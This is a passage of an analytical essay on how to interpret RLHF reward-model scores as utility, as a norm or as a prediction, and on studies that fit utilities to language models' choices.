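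These amounts didn't follow the logistic distribution that Whitfill and Slocum say Bradley–Terry implies. They were more concentrated around the centre and had thinner tails. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained only on winners. The comparison favours the model trained on amounts because the test also used amounts, but it suggests that the amounts contain information that the winners alone don't.

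Money gives a scale on which 5 is five times as much as 1, but only with further assumptions. Whitfill and Slocum assume that an extra dollar is always worth the same to a given person. To use the amounts for gambles, they must also assume that a 50% chance of a $10 improvement is worth as much as a certain $5 improvement. They correct for differences between labelers by dividing each person's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, so someone who thinks every improvement matters a great deal counts the same as someone who thinks none matters much. Labelers also won't pay to remove an error they don't notice, such as an overdose.

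Stated amounts can also contradict one another. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested language models that estimate how much a person would pay for things. The difference between the amounts for two items should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping them. Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the models' answers. A developer could run a similar check on human labelers. A labeler's price for switching from Z to Y plus their price for switching from Y to X should equal their price for switching from Z to X.

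### Three readings of the score

People who use reward models could mean at least three things by the score.

On the utility reading, the score estimates how much people value a response. This reading is most plausible when participants choose answers they would like to receive themselves. If they all agree on the value of each response and the noise is as the model assumes, enough data will recover their utilities up to a constant. Aouad and colleagues point out that the standard RLHF objective then corresponds to maximising the population's average utility, a common measure of social welfare in economics.

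A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives a further reason to maximise a sum of utilities. The theorem, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain it, assumes that every person and the AI system satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that everyone shares the same beliefs, and that the system prefers whatever everybody prefers. Under these assumptions, the system's utility must be a weighted sum of people's utilities. But the theorem requires each person's ranking of gambles, which the clicks don't contain, and it doesn't specify the weights.

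Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend the norm reading, under which the score estimates how well a response meets a standard such as harmlessness or truthfulness. They argue that developers already use RLHF this way, even when they describe it as alignment with human preferences. Their best argument is that the norm reading explains how a majority of raters can be wrong. If most raters don't notice antisemitic tropes, a chatbot trained on their judgments will cause harm, and it would be odd to conclude that the tropes are harmless because most raters chose responses containing them.

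The norm reading is better at explaining what raters are trying to judge than at explaining the numbers. A standard can rank two responses without specifying how much better one is, and a score gap of 2 doesn't mean one response meets the standard twice as well. The standard would also need to specify which risks are acceptable. A developer could write that down, for example by stating how many unnecessary refusals are as bad as one dangerous answer. Whitfill and Slocum prefer a similar interpretation, in which the relevant preference between chatbots is the developer's, not the labelers'.

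On the prediction reading, the score only predicts which response a rater will choose. The training loss measures nothing else, and Lambert describes the reward model as trained for accuracy at classifying preferences, not for the quality of the resulting chatbot. The prediction can be good whether raters follow a rule, report their tastes or guess what the company wants, so this reading assumes the least. But it gives no reason to maximise the score, because predicting that raters will choose a response doesn't show that a chatbot should write it.

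### When the guideline or the raters are wrong

Suppose a user writes that limescale is poisonous and asks how to remove it. One response explains that limescale is harmless and then gives directions. The other agrees that it is poisonous and gives the same directions. Now consider two ways in which raters might come to choose the second response:

- The guideline tells them to choose the response that agrees with the user, and they follow it.
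- The guideline tells them to choose the more accurate response, but most of them also think limescale is poisonous.

If the percentages are the same, the two sets of clicks give the same scores. The three readings give different accounts of what has gone wrong:

| Reading | Bad rule, applied correctly | Good rule, misapplied |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | The rule may have overridden what people want | The score may match what raters want, but they want it because of a false belief |
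| Norm | The score fits the written rule but not good assistance | The score doesn't fit the written rule |
| Prediction | The score is accurate | The score is accurate |

On the utility reading, a developer with a bad guideline should ask people what they prefer, and raters who ignore the guideline and choose what they like may improve the data. On the norm reading, those raters are making mistakes, and the developer should rewrite the guideline if it is bad. If raters misapply a good guideline, the developer should train them or hire better-informed ones.

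The norm reading works only if the standard is more than the text of the guideline. If "better" just means "better by these instructions", raters who follow a bad rule are right by definition, and nothing is wrong with the score. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this by holding that the people affected should negotiate and agree on the standards, which gives outsiders grounds to call a company's guideline mistaken. They also argue that the preferences a developer collects are only evidence of what we care about, so how the developer combines them shouldn't define what is right.

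The prediction reading is correct about both cases but doesn't help the developer choose between rewriting the guideline and retraining the raters. For data collected with a detailed guideline, the norm reading is more useful because it distinguishes a faulty guideline from raters who misapply it. The utility reading suits data in which people choose for themselves, though the comparisons support only a ranking unless someone also asks about gambles or importance.

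### A utility for language models

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also applies the word "utility" to scores fitted to the choices of language models. The researchers asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, using 500 outcomes that ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked each question in both orders, usually ten times, and fitted Thurstone's model with a separate average and spread for each outcome. They call the average the outcome's utility. They warn against confusing this utility with a reward model's score, which guides a chatbot's training but need not match any values the chatbot has.

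The case for a utility in the order sense is fairly good. The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately for more capable models, and for the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. But many of these outcomes are easy to rank. Chawla and colleagues used harder choices and smaller models, and found that one model would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Mazeika and colleagues' model gives each outcome its own spread, which allows some failures of strong stochastic transitivity. It cannot produce this cycle, because the outcome with the higher average utility always wins more than half the time.

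Unlike the developers of reward models, Mazeika and colleagues asked about gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They fitted a utility to each gamble from a language model's choices and compared it with the average utility of the gamble's outcomes. The difference was smaller in more capable models. They found a similar trend for events whose probabilities the model had to judge, such as which party would win an election.

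This is evidence about a von Neumann–Morgenstern index, and it goes beyond what the paper's definition of utility would support. Mazeika and colleagues say that preferences fix a utility only up to monotonic transformations, meaning any rescaling that keeps the order. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and an even gamble between the first and last has a utility of 1. The gamble passes the test because its utility equals the average of those two outcomes. Cubing every number keeps the order, but the first and last outcomes now average 4 while the gamble's utility is still 1, so it fails. Passing therefore depends on whether the scale derived from the noise in a model's choices also ranks gambles by their averages. That could easily have been false, and it was much less accurate for the less capable models.

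The best-known result in "Utility Engineering" is an estimate that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Such an exchange rate depends on which quantities the model ranks as equal, so rescaling the utilities doesn't change it as long as their order stays the same. But the estimate also depends on a fitted curve in which utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, especially for quantities the model never compared.

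When a model had no clear favourite between two outcomes, it sometimes gave the same answer, "A" or "B", whichever outcome came first. Mazeika and colleagues interpreted this as the model's way of expressing indifference, and found that averaging over both orders made the fitted utilities more accurate. That supports averaging, but the same answers could also come from a model that finds the outcomes incommensurable or simply tends to answer "A".

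A utility fitted to choices also does not necessarily motivate behavior. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of new choices. Zhou and Ackerman then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and grant abstracts, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome the work would fund preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

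The models could do better work, since they produced the preferred version 77% of the time when urged to try hard. They also took the sponsor into account. When the money would go to a harmful cause, the judges preferred their work to work done with no cause attached only about 40% of the time. The models may have treated the promised outcomes as fictional, or training may have taught them to avoid helping harmful causes without giving them goals of their own. Mazeika and colleagues had found that the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when answering in their own words, but that test still measures what a model says it would choose. Rawat recommends treating tests of this kind as diagnostics of a trained system, not as evidence that it has a stable utility in the welfare economist's sense.
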